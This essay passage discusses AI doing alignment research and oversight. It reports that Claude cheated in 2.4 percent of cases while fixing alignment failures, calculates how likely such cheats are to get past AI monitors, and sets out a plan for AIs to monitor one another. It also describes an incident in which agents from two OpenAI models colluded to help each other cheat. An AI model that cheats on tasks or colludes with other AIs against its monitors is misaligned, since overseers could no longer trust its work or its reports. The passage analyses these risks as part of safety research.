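The most important reason for hope is that AI could do alignment research, which could speed up repairs as much as AI speeds up everything else. AI already does some of the oversight, including Claude's review of 9.2 million transcripts. Four Signals' *Anthropic’s Claude fixed all 10 alignment failures* (2026) reports that Claude fixed all ten failures in one piece of research and then tried to cheat 2.4 percent of the time. Fixing a known failure is probably easier than discovering one that nobody has noticed, so this result may not carry over to the hardest part of the problem.

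Even a cheating rate of 2.4 percent would matter in a large research programme. If Claude cheated at that rate, independently on each task, the chance of at least one cheat in 100 tasks would be about 91 percent. If a second AI caught nine out of ten cheats, the chance that at least one got through would fall to about 21 percent. More checkers would lower it further if they didn't all make the same mistakes or cover for one another.

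Kokotajlo doesn't reject this approach, and AI 2040's Plan A relies on it. Independently trained AIs would first monitor one another, while teams of people and machines kept trying to defeat the monitoring. Researchers would then use better data and interpretability to build honest AIs about as capable as the top human experts. Huge numbers of these AIs would look for ways to make more capable systems safe. He thinks this would probably work if governments carried out the plan very well, but he doesn't expect them to, so his overall view is that "we are not going to solve these problems in time".

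The Hugging Face incident gives another reason for caution, apart from deadlines. OpenAI had intended its agents to work separately, but copies of two different models found one another, shared their discoveries and helped one another cheat. AIs that are supposed to check each other's alignment research might do the same. Both models came from OpenAI, however, so AIs that different companies trained separately might be better at checking each other's work.
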